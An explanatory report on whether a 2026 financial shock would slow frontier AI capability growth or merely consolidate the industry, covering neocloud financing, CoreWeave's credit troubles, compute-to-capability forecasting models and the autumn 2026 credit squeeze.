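# Would a financial shock slow frontier AI progress or only consolidate it?

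## What would a financial shock change, and what would count as slowing?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the organisations whose best models are the most capable of the day or close to it. They use enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. By early 2026, the compute for one frontier training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, cost about $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report projected a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

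Much of the money for the AI build-out comes from lenders and shareholders. Hindustan Times' *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026) reported that companies involved, from chipmakers to electricity utilities, borrowed nearly $850 billion in roughly the first ten months of 2026, about four times what they borrowed in 2023. The bank JPMorgan Chase expects capital spending on AI (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) to total about $5.5 trillion by 2030, with debt covering three-quarters of it.

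A financial shock is a sharp fall in the supply of credit or equity, or a sharp rise in its price. Some people expect such a shock to slow the growth of compute, and therefore of AI capabilities. Others expect the richest technology companies to buy the weak ones and carry on.

### One dollar, from lender to training run

Three kinds of company matter here. Incumbents, such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, pay for AI mainly with profits from their other businesses. Independent labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop frontier models without a large profitable parent. Neoclouds are newer companies that buy AI chips, usually with debt, and rent them out. Some firms don't fit neatly into one category. SpaceX, for example, borrows heavily for chips but also earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet.

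Suppose a pension fund lends a dollar to CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, by buying one of its bonds. CoreWeave spends the dollar on Nvidia chips and installs them in a building that it leases for 15 years or more. It rents out the capacity for shorter periods to customers including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* compared this combination of long leases and shorter rentals with the office-space company WeWork. OpenAI then chooses what to run, using part of its capacity as research compute, for experiments and for training models, and the rest as serving compute, which runs finished models for customers. If the pension fund's dollar pays for research compute, it funds a tiny part of a training run.

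CoreWeave repays the fund out of the rent it collects from OpenAI. OpenAI pays that rent from customers' fees and, where those fall short, from its own investors' money. Outside money therefore enters the chain twice, at the data centre and at the lab. A neocloud with willing lenders is still in trouble if its largest tenant cannot raise equity.

Incumbents finance data centres differently. Meta can pay for one from its advertising profits or issue an ordinary bond. It can also have a separate company own the site, as it did in El Paso, Texas. Meta holds 20% of that company and the asset manager BlackRock holds 80%. The company borrowed $13 billion in August 2026 to build the campus, and Meta agreed to lease it for 20 years. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes how this structure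 turns an upfront cost into years of rent and keeps most of the debt off the incumbent's balance sheet. Incumbents use their data centres for their own models and also rent capacity to independent labs, including some in which they own stakes.

### Spreads, swaps, cash flow and commitments

A credit spread is the extra yield a borrower pays over a safe government bond. If the government pays 4% and a neocloud pays 10%, the spread is six percentage points, or $600 million a year on $10 billion of debt. When spreads widen, some projects that were worth financing at the old rate no longer are.

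A credit default swap is an insurance contract on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The premium is a rough measure of perceived risk. If it is 6 cents per dollar insured and lenders would recover 40 cents of each dollar after a default, the seller breaks even when the chance of default is 10% a year (6 cents divided by a loss of 60), which compounds to about 41% over five years. The real odds are usually somewhat lower, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk. By similar reasoning, swap prices in October 2026 implied a chance above 60% that CoreWeave would default within five years.

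Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending, the definition that Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, apply to the incumbents. A company with positive free cash flow can pay for its own expansion, and one with negative free cash flow needs somebody else's money. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its accounts for the first three months of 2026, gives a stark example:

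| CoreWeave, January to March 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 2.98 |
| Spending on property and equipment | −7.70 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−4.71** |
| New debt | 3.29 |
| Repayment of old debt | −1.34 |
| Sale of new shares | 1.99 |
| Other items | −0.04 |
| **Change in cash** | **−0.81** |

CoreWeave held $4.13 billion in cash at the start of January, some of it restricted. With the same purchases and no new debt or shares, its runway, the time it could operate before its cash ran out, was less than three months. Stopping chip purchases would have extended it. The $2.98 billion in operating cash flow also makes CoreWeave's position look stronger than it was, because about two-thirds of it came from timing, chiefly the collection of old invoices, advance payments from customers and a rise in its own unpaid bills.

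A take-or-pay commitment obliges a customer to pay for capacity whether or not the customer uses it. These contracts are why lenders will finance a neocloud. CoreWeave (2026) reported a revenue backlog of about $104 billion on 30 June, mostly for services that customers have signed for but not yet received. For a lab, the same contract is a fixed cost that it cannot cut in a bad year. However, Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reported that some contracts let customers withdraw if a data centre runs three or six months late, and that a hedge fund refused a deal for that reason.

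### Two views of what happens next

A financial shock could slow frontier AI progress by reducing investment in compute. Developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year, and they have also found better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. Sustaining that growth in compute requires ever larger investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints, and capability gains would then depend more on algorithms alone. But algorithmic progress could slow too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model of this effect in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capability. The model assumes that compute, rather than human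 or AI labour, limits algorithmic research.

One argument that a financial shock would consolidate the industry is that the largest companies have the cash to survive it. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the danger to the railroad busts and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Grace Blakeley (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, argues from the left that the large technology companies are organised well enough to gain from a crash. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that these companies can bear short-term losses and, because they own the cloud, earn money from everyone else's demand for AI. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, quotes a post in which Elon Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds, though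 Musk is not neutral, since SpaceX competes for the same loans. Feeley expects well-rated companies that own power supplies to buy what is left of the neoclouds at a discount.

There is some historical support for the consolidation view. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, found that other firms absorbed between 60% and 80% of the companies that failed over four decades. It also found that total private investment in AI never stayed halved for long, because when funding for one popular branch of AI collapsed, money moved to the next. That second finding may not hold for the present wave, which incumbents are funding from their balance sheets and with debt, since most of the earlier waves were funded by venture capital.

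The two camps are largely answering different questions. One is about a rate and the other about ownership. A chip that changes hands in a bankruptcy can go on computing for its new owner, so consolidation can preserve the chips that already exist. Growth depends on chips that nobody has ordered yet. An incumbent could buy a failed neocloud's data centres, cancel its own plans for new ones, and so make both camps right. Four outcomes are possible:

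| | Capability growth slows | Capability growth does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer frontier developers** | Incumbents absorb weaker labs, but the combined companies order fewer new chips than the separate ones would have. | Incumbents absorb weaker labs and expand compute as fast as before. |
| **As many frontier developers** | Every developer survives on a smaller budget and postpones new data centres. | New investors or incumbents refinance the labs. Shareholders and some neocloud lenders take the losses. |

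### Three shocks

Which outcome is likeliest depends on who loses access to money. Three cases cover most of the range.

In a *weak-borrower squeeze*, lenders refuse neoclouds and other companies with poor credit, or charge them rates they cannot afford. Independent labs can still sell shares, and incumbents can still borrow at a modest premium. The autumn of 2026 most resembled this kind of shock. CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply, but Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Huxiu. The consolidation view is strongest in this case because financially healthy companies can buy from companies that are desperate to sell.

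A *funding freeze* cuts off new debt and equity for every independent lab and every neocloud. The labs must then live on revenue, cash in the bank and whatever the incumbents will give them. Incumbents keep their own profits and can still issue bonds. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) put the expected spending of OpenAI and Anthropic on data centres, chips and computing power at $1.3 trillion through 2030.

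A *demand crash* is a fall in AI spending and share prices that also hurts the incumbents. Their cloud revenue disappoints, their stakes in the labs lose value, and their shareholders press them to stop building. Paul Krugman says in *After the Bubble Bursts* that a burst AI bubble would almost surely bring a recession, which would hurt the incumbents' other businesses. The incumbents, who are the natural buyers, would then have less to spend when the most companies were for sale.

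One case can turn into another. Nvidia has offered to cover as much as $300 billion of debt that customers took on to buy its chips, so it would bear part of the losses from a wave of neocloud defaults. An analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities told Bloomberg that much of what neoclouds still need to raise may depend on backing from technology giants with huge financing needs of their own. In *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised the possibility that slower progress causes the crash, because research stalls on some unforeseen difficulty. Someone who saw only falling share prices and slower progress could easily mistake which caused the other.

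### What would count as slowing

Three measurements separate the outcomes: the growth of compute, the growth of capability, and the number of independent frontier developers.

A lab's training compute can grow at a different rate from its total compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a lab can keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even as its total stock grows more slowly, by giving training a larger share. Someone tracking only training runs could therefore miss the effect of a shock for a while.

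A fall in the level of compute is also different from a fall in its growth rate. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2 times a year. Suppose that a shock destroys half of a stock growing at that pace, and growth then resumes as before. Compare a shock that destroys nothing but halves the growth rate, to about 1.48 times a year:

| Compute, with today's stock as 1 | At once | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
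|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 1 | 2.2 | 10.6 | 51.5 |
| Half the stock lost once | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| Growth rate halved | 1 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 7.2 |

The one-off loss causes a delay of about ten and a half months, which never gets longer. Slower growth looks harmless at first, but its effect exceeds that of the one-off loss after about 21 months, and by the fifth year it has left a sevenfold gap that is still widening. Headlines in the first year of a crisis would probably focus on the one-off loss, even though slower growth has the larger effect over time.

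Capability has to be measured separately because compute does not convert into it one for one. Whitfill and colleagues use the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and under their rule, halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time to about fourteen months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, uses a different rule, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. If research compute stopped growing, the growth rate of the time horizon would fade towards zero under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, whereas in *Agreements Have a Clock* a constant amount of compute would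 sustain a constant pace of progress, or a rising one as better models helped with the research.

The number of independent frontier developers is the number under separate control. Google's AI division and Anthropic each count as one, but a lab no longer counts once an incumbent takes control of it, even if it keeps its name.

These numbers mean little without a baseline, and the old trend is a poor one because Epoch AI expected compute growth to slow even without a shock. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. On Epoch's estimates, longer lead times alone would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth, so a cut in capital spending might not slow progress for a couple of years,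 by which time new advances might have revived investment. A financial shock therefore counts as slowing frontier AI if capability grows more slowly than it would have without the shock, and continues to do so after the chips already on order have arrived.

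## How far would less investment slow capability growth?

The argument for a slowdown is that a financial shock would reduce research spending, lower spending would limit compute, and limited compute would slow capability growth. Economists have studied the first step, how tight credit affects research. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that investment in compute will grow more slowly and that AI progress will slow with it. Whitfill and colleagues estimate how long the delays would be. METR's researchers took a milder view in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon. They expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

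### Does tight credit cut research?

Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012), in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, compared research spending with the business cycle at 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms with easy access to credit spent more on research in bad times and less in good ones. A common explanation is that firms give up fewer sales by assigning engineers to research in a slump, when there are fewer orders to fill. Firms that struggled to borrow instead cut research spending sharply in recessions and did not raise it by as much in recoveries, which suggests that a temporary credit squeeze can cause a lasting shortfall in research spending.

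The reversal appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, or whose firms own few tangible assets that a lender could seize. Independent labs fit both descriptions because they depend on investors, rent much of their compute, and hold most of their value in models and staff. Incumbents look more like the French firms that could borrow freely, but less than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

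The Great Depression is a closer parallel to a collapse in lending than an ordinary recession is. *Crisis Innovation*, a study of American patents in that period, found that distress at local banks reduced patenting by independent inventors. Some of those inventors moved into firms, which in the long run produced patents with greater impact. The study found no immediate exodus of inventors from the affected areas.

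The Depression affected inventors roughly as the consolidation camp expects a shock to affect AI labs. But AI researchers need equipment that is harder to get. An inventor who joined a firm in the 1930s could resume a project with a bench and some materials, while a researcher who leaves a failed lab for Google needs a share of Google's chips, which are already in use.

The two studies support the view that a financial shock would reduce spending, and they suggest that it would most affect organisations without profits of their own. Neither gives a percentage that can be applied to OpenAI, so the size of the cut has to be assumed.

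### What a dollar of spending buys

Growth in training compute has three sources:

growth in training compute = growth in spending on chips × growth in compute per dollar × growth in the length of training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. According to its November 2026 figures, chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 and by 1.4 leaves about 2.4, so spending on the chips behind the largest runs must have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Any errors in the other three figures carry over into this one, because it is calculated from them.

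By coincidence, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also found 2.4-fold growth a year since 2016, but in the cost of a training run, with the price of the chips spread over their working life. A longer run uses up more of that life and so costs more. A formula that starts from the cost of a run should therefore leave out run length, which would otherwise be counted twice.

On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains count equally, spending accounts for a little over half of the growth in training compute. If spending stayed flat, better chips and longer runs could still roughly double training compute each year. But Epoch thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions, and a cluster training one model for ten months is unavailable for other work during that time. If run length also stopped increasing, further growth would have to come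 from better chips.

"Flat spending" means different things for a company that rents chips and a company that buys them. A renter with a fixed budget gets more compute only as compute becomes cheaper. A buyer with a fixed budget keeps last year's chips and adds this year's. Take a company whose stock of compute has been growing 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch estimated for OpenAI, and suppose that compute per dollar improves by 35% a year. That is a little below Epoch's latest figure, to allow for chipmakers bringing out new generations more slowly when orders fall. Ignoring chips that wear out, two years of flat spending would have these effects:

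| | Compute after two years, with today's stock as 1 |
|---|---|
| Trend continues at 2.2-fold a year | 4.8 |
| The company buys the same dollar amount of chips each year | 2.7 |
| The company rents, with the same budget each year | 1.8 |
| The company buys nothing | 1.0 |

A freeze therefore hurts labs that rent chips more than labs that own them, and most independent labs rent. A glut of chips could reduce the harm by pushing rental prices down faster than 35% a year.

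Growth across the industry had already slowed before the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Some signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

### Why the effect would arrive late

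Compute arrives long after someone decides to pay for it. Epoch AI estimates the following lead times:

| What the developer needs | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
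| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Data centre construction times vary widely. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to take four or five years.

If lenders and shareholders stopped funding new projects in January 2027, data centres already under construction would keep opening through 2027 and into 2028. Total compute would keep rising, so the shock might seem harmless at the end of 2027. In 2028, compute would begin to fall short of what it would have been without the shock, because no new sites had been started in 2027.

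This buffer depends on the buyer being able to pay the remaining bills. CoreWeave spends far more on equipment than its operations bring in, so it needs new loans to fill the buildings it has already begun. The buffer for a neocloud like CoreWeave could be as short as the half-year it takes to receive chips, and perhaps shorter if the supplier wants cash. An incumbent that pays from its own profits would get the full one to three years.

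The same lag applies to the recovery. Once funding returned, developers would again wait a year or two for new data centres, so a two-year funding shortage would still cause a compute shortage of about two years, only later. A very short freeze might do less damage, because builders could catch up on some of the delayed work.

Edelman and Ho also explain why investors would be unlikely to commit money far enough ahead to protect it from a shock. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next increase or stop.

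### From compute to capability

Whitfill and colleagues build their forecast from two equations. The first makes the time horizon, *Y*, depend on effective compute, which is training compute, *C*, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second describes how fast algorithms improve. It is a standard economic model of research, with the compute used for experiments, *E*, as the only input:

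rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ is the return on extra experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If *E* grows steadily, *A* eventually grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. Growth in compute therefore raises capabilities through both larger training runs and more experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues then note that compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under their equations, that can happen only if *F* is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. They estimate an exponent of 0.454, which makes that factor about 2.8. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute.

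Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in 30 data points. That rose to 95% after a correction for the Llama models, which were all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size. But the trend bends downward a little at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

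The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On the old trend, AI agents would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033, and an 80% success rate on the same tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. A 50% success rate on week-long tasks would be delayed by only two years, because most of the compute it requires arrives before the slowdown. If returns to compute diminish, for which the bend in the line is weak evidence, that delay would also be seven years.

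These delays come from a lasting slowdown that OpenAI itself projected without a crisis. A financial shock would start sooner, so it would delay the near milestones too. It could also be shorter, so its effect on the distant milestones would depend on how fast investment grew afterwards.

The weakest assumption is that compute alone limits research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested it by adding human researchers to the second equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. A shock that also stopped hiring would bring the cut back towards 50%, so including researchers makes little difference.

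A more serious problem for strict proportionality is that capability growth appears to have sped up in 2024 while growth in training compute did not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. On that scale, the growth of the best models nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, but METR's data on time horizons contain a similar break. According to Epoch's figures, training compute grew at about the same fivefold rate before and after.

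The break came several months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so those models probably did not start it. Ho and colleagues do credit them with some of the later gains. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because developers adopted reasoning models so quickly. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so compute still mattered. But a new idea that arrived during a crisis could raise capability in the same way and hide some of the crisis's effect on progress.

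### A two-year freeze

Suppose that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms triple what developers get from each unit of it. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. If spending were frozen for two years, with run length constant and compute per dollar improving by 35% a year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year (1.35 × 3).

Because growth compounds, the right way to compare growth of 4.05-fold a year with growth of 15-fold is by their logarithms. The logarithm of 4.05 is about 52% of the logarithm of 15, so progress runs at roughly half its usual pace. After two years, effective compute has grown about 16-fold. On the old trend it would have reached that level in a little over one year, so the freeze delays progress by just under a year.

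The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows well. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold.

| Gain from algorithms, per year | Normal growth of effective compute, per year | Growth during the freeze, per year | Share of normal pace | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
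| 1× (none) | 5× | 1.35× | 19% | 20 months |
| 3× | 15× | 4× | 52% | 12 months |
| 6× | 30× | 8× | 62% | 9 months |
| 50× | 250× | 68× | 76% | 6 months |

The extremes of that range deserve little weight. Ho and colleagues had to estimate how much capability rises with compute when algorithms stay the same, and they had enough data for only three families of Llama models. The first two families imply algorithmic gains of fivefold and fourfold a year. The third, Llama 3.1, implies 20-fold and produces the 50-fold upper limit. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the delay is about ten months. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold a year gives eleven months.

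Losing a year of progress would be noticeable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a year is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If time horizons double every seven months, a one-year delay would leave the best agents handling tasks less than a third as long as they otherwise would have.

Other assumptions change the result less. With Epoch's latest figure for chips, a 49% improvement a year, the delay in the threefold case is about 11 months. If spending halved at the start and then stayed flat, the delay would be about 15 months. The largest limitation is that the calculation assumes every frontier developer freezes spending at once. If even one incumbent kept expanding at the old rate, the best model might arrive almost on schedule, and the delay would affect its competitors instead.

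If spending resumed its old growth rate after the freeze, capability would improve at its old pace but stay about a year behind the old trend. Investment would have to grow faster than it did during the boom for capability to catch up.

### Does scarce compute slow algorithms too?

The freeze example unrealistically assumes that algorithms keep improving at full speed while researchers get almost no additional compute. Edelman and Ho expect new algorithms to be harder to find when researchers run fewer and smaller experiments. Experiments also use far more compute than the attention given to large training runs would suggest. In one check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training runs take only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

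Their second equation gives a rough upper limit on the delay. After the two-year freeze, compute is about 20 months behind its old trend. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, it must eventually fall 20 months behind too, and so must capability. This holds whether algorithms normally improve threefold or sixfold a year.

The damage would take time to appear, because researchers would still be working through ideas they can explore with their existing chips. If β equals 1, a constant amount of research compute adds the same absolute amount to *A* each year. Algorithms then improve about 3.7-fold over the two-year freeze, instead of ninefold. The delay is nearly 16 months when the freeze ends, and it keeps growing after the money returns.

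| How algorithms respond to the freeze (normal gain 3× a year) | Delay when the freeze ends | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|
| They keep improving threefold a year | 12 months | 12 months |
| They slow gradually as experiments run short | 16 months | 20 months |
| They slow at once, in proportion to compute | 20 months | 20 months |

The usual reply is that a lab that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to use compute efficiently, and that researchers who would have been scaling up a model can work on making it cheaper. METR researchers similarly predicted that investment in algorithms would partly compensate for limits on compute. People often cite the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with restricted access to the best chips. According to Epoch, its V3 model needed no more compute than a customer could rent from an ordinary cloud provider.

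The reply is plausible as far as it goes, but it requires algorithms to improve much faster than usual. For effective compute to keep growing fifteenfold a year during the freeze, algorithms would have to improve about elevenfold a year instead of threefold. On a logarithmic scale, researchers would have to make progress more than twice as fast, with far less new compute than they expected. If algorithms normally improve sixfold a year, they would have to improve 22-fold. DeepSeek doesn't settle the matter, because we can infer little from an efficient model about how many more ideas the same researchers would have found with more chips. Frontier developers also had strong reasons to save compute during the boom, since any saving let them train a better model on the same cluster.

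Some compute savings may also show up only in large experiments. Ho and colleagues say that algorithmic progress might be faster at large scales of compute than at small ones, but they lacked the data to test this. If it is, a lab that can afford only small experiments will miss some of the most valuable improvements. If good ideas show up just as clearly in small experiments, researchers can keep finding them through a long freeze. Giving comparable teams different compute budgets and measuring what they discover could help answer this.

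AI systems that do research could shorten the delay more than people economizing would. Whitfill and colleagues assume there would be no runaway process in which AI improves AI software without additional hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author labels a rough research note, argues that a shortage of compute may well not prevent such a process. If that is right, and if AI can take over most research on algorithms before or during a freeze, the delay could be much shorter than a year. But automated researchers also need chips, which a lab with a frozen budget would have to take from its experiments, its training runs or its paying customers.

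## Who lost access to money in the autumn of 2026?

The two-year freeze is hypothetical, but AI funding did begin to tighten in October 2026. By early December, some companies could borrow only at very high rates, while others had raised record sums. The episode is a partial test of both the slowdown view and the consolidation view.

### How the squeeze unfolded

Borrowing was already getting more expensive in September. Yields on ten-year US government bonds had just risen more sharply than in any other quarter this century, according to The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026). Late that month Oracle, a software company and large cloud provider, sought to defer payments on a New Mexico data centre because the site's power supply was delayed. 董 reported in early October, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, that three large banks, Société Générale,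 Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi, had become more cautious about data-centre loans. Developers had sold four high-yield data-centre bonds since July, all at a discount. Only three of the previous ten had sold at a discount.

CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply in the second week of October. Mint's *AI spending vs returns* links the sell-off to OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock-market listing and to slower quarterly sales growth at Anthropic. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion below what the company had signalled. By 15 October, CoreWeave's bonds cost less than 80 cents on the dollar. Buyers at that price still receive full interest and, if CoreWeave survives, full repayment, so the yield rose to about 15%, from 10% in July.

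By the end of the month, at least 18 data-centre financings had double-digit yields, according to Bloomberg. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was seeking $10 billion less than before (EconoTimes, *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026).

Oracle sold $20 billion of shares and bonds on 2 November, and on 19 November Anthropic completed the largest stock-market debut on record. But six days later, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose by a record amount, and one of its bonds due in 2031 yielded 18%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*.

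The pressure eased in the first days of December. CoreWeave sold a $4.35 billion loan after investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*. Its bonds due in 2032 recovered to 79 cents on the dollar from a low of 72 the week before. Insurance against a CoreWeave default still cost more than twice as much as in June.

| Borrower | Price of money | What it could raise |
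|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, on its own credit | Bond yields of 10% in July, 15% in mid-October and 18% on 25 November | It stopped seeking unsecured debt |
| CoreWeave, with chips and a Meta contract as security | About 7.4% | $4.35 billion in December |
| SoftBank, OpenAI's heavily indebted backer | Nearly 10% | $11 billion in September |
| Oracle | Bond yields of about 9% in late November | $20 billion of shares and bonds in November |
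| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Credit spreads up about 0.25 percentage points by early October | $214 billion of debt by mid-October |
| OpenAI | Target valuation down from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion | Up to $20 billion sought, still unfinished on 1 December |
| Anthropic | $83 a share, above the planned $70 to $78 | $81.3 billion share sale, plus $26 billion from seven technology companies |

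### CoreWeave's two interest rates

On 25 November, five-year insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost about 13.1 cents a year for each dollar insured, according to a German market report, *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. If we again assume that lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar, that price implies a default risk of about 22% a year, or 71% over five years. Bloomberg's figure was also just above 70%, and Globes cites a Reuters estimate of 68%.

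Users of Polymarket, a betting site, put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by the end of 2027 at 21%, close to the default risk of about 24% that the swap price implies for the same period. The match is only rough evidence, because a company can default without going bankrupt and the betting market is tiny, with about $435,000 traded.

Lenders had good reasons to worry. In the third quarter, CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million but had net interest costs of $846 million. It owed $47.5 billion at the end of September. But it was not about to run out of money, because it had $5.7 billion of unused credit and its managers expected existing funding to cover its obligations for a year.

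The 18% yield was on bonds that CoreWeave had already sold, so it didn't raise the interest the company owed on them, but investors would probably have demanded a similar yield on new bonds. Chief executive Michael Intrator said in November that the company would not raise unsecured debt at such rates and would pay for most of its further expansion with loans backed by customer contracts.

The December loan was one of these. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reports that a separate entity borrows the money and pledges the chips that CoreWeave will run for Meta. The banks first offered the loan at 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate, for a yield of at least 7.6%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). Strong demand let them cut the margin to 3 points, which puts the yield at about 7.4%. On $4.35 billion,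 the difference between 7.4% and 18% is about $460 million a year before any repayments.

Lenders also advance more against some customers' contracts than others. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), from an investment newsletter, describes an earlier loan to CoreWeave that advanced 90% against one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's. If other lenders do the same, a neocloud needs more of its own money to buy chips for OpenAI than for Microsoft. New compute could then shift towards incumbents even if none of them buys a lab or a neocloud, and a count of independent companies would miss this form of consolidation.

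Borrowing could be expensive even for companies with a strong customer. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data centre for Meta, had to sell its bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and pay 7.875% interest. Bonds for Meta's Hyperion site traded just below 92 cents in October, and those for the Microsoft-backed Excalibur project traded below 88. Investors worried about construction delays at such sites. Higher government yields also reduce the value of existing fixed-rate bonds, whereas CoreWeave's new loan has a floating rate.

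UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026) describes a much larger deal, a $44 billion package in which a separate entity buys Nvidia chips and leases them to SpaceX. Most of the debt received preliminary ratings well above junk. Barclays expects such structures to make up a larger share of highly rated AI borrowing in 2027.

### Oracle, SoftBank and the incumbents

CoreWeave got most of the headlines, but neoclouds account for a small part of AI borrowing. Hindustan Times gives figures for most types of borrower from January to mid-October 2026, and subtracting them from the total of nearly $850 billion leaves the last row:

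| Borrower | New debt, $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 214 | 25% |
| SoftBank and SpaceX | 91 | 11% |
| Chipmakers and their suppliers | 84 | 10% |
| Separate entities that own data centres | 79 | 9% |
| Ten listed neoclouds | 57 | 7% |
| Oracle | 25 | 3% |
| Other equipment suppliers and electricity utilities | about 300 | 35% |

Even if lenders had refused every listed neocloud from January onwards, total borrowing would have fallen by only 7%. The effect on frontier labs could have been larger, because neoclouds spend much of their money on chips that labs use.

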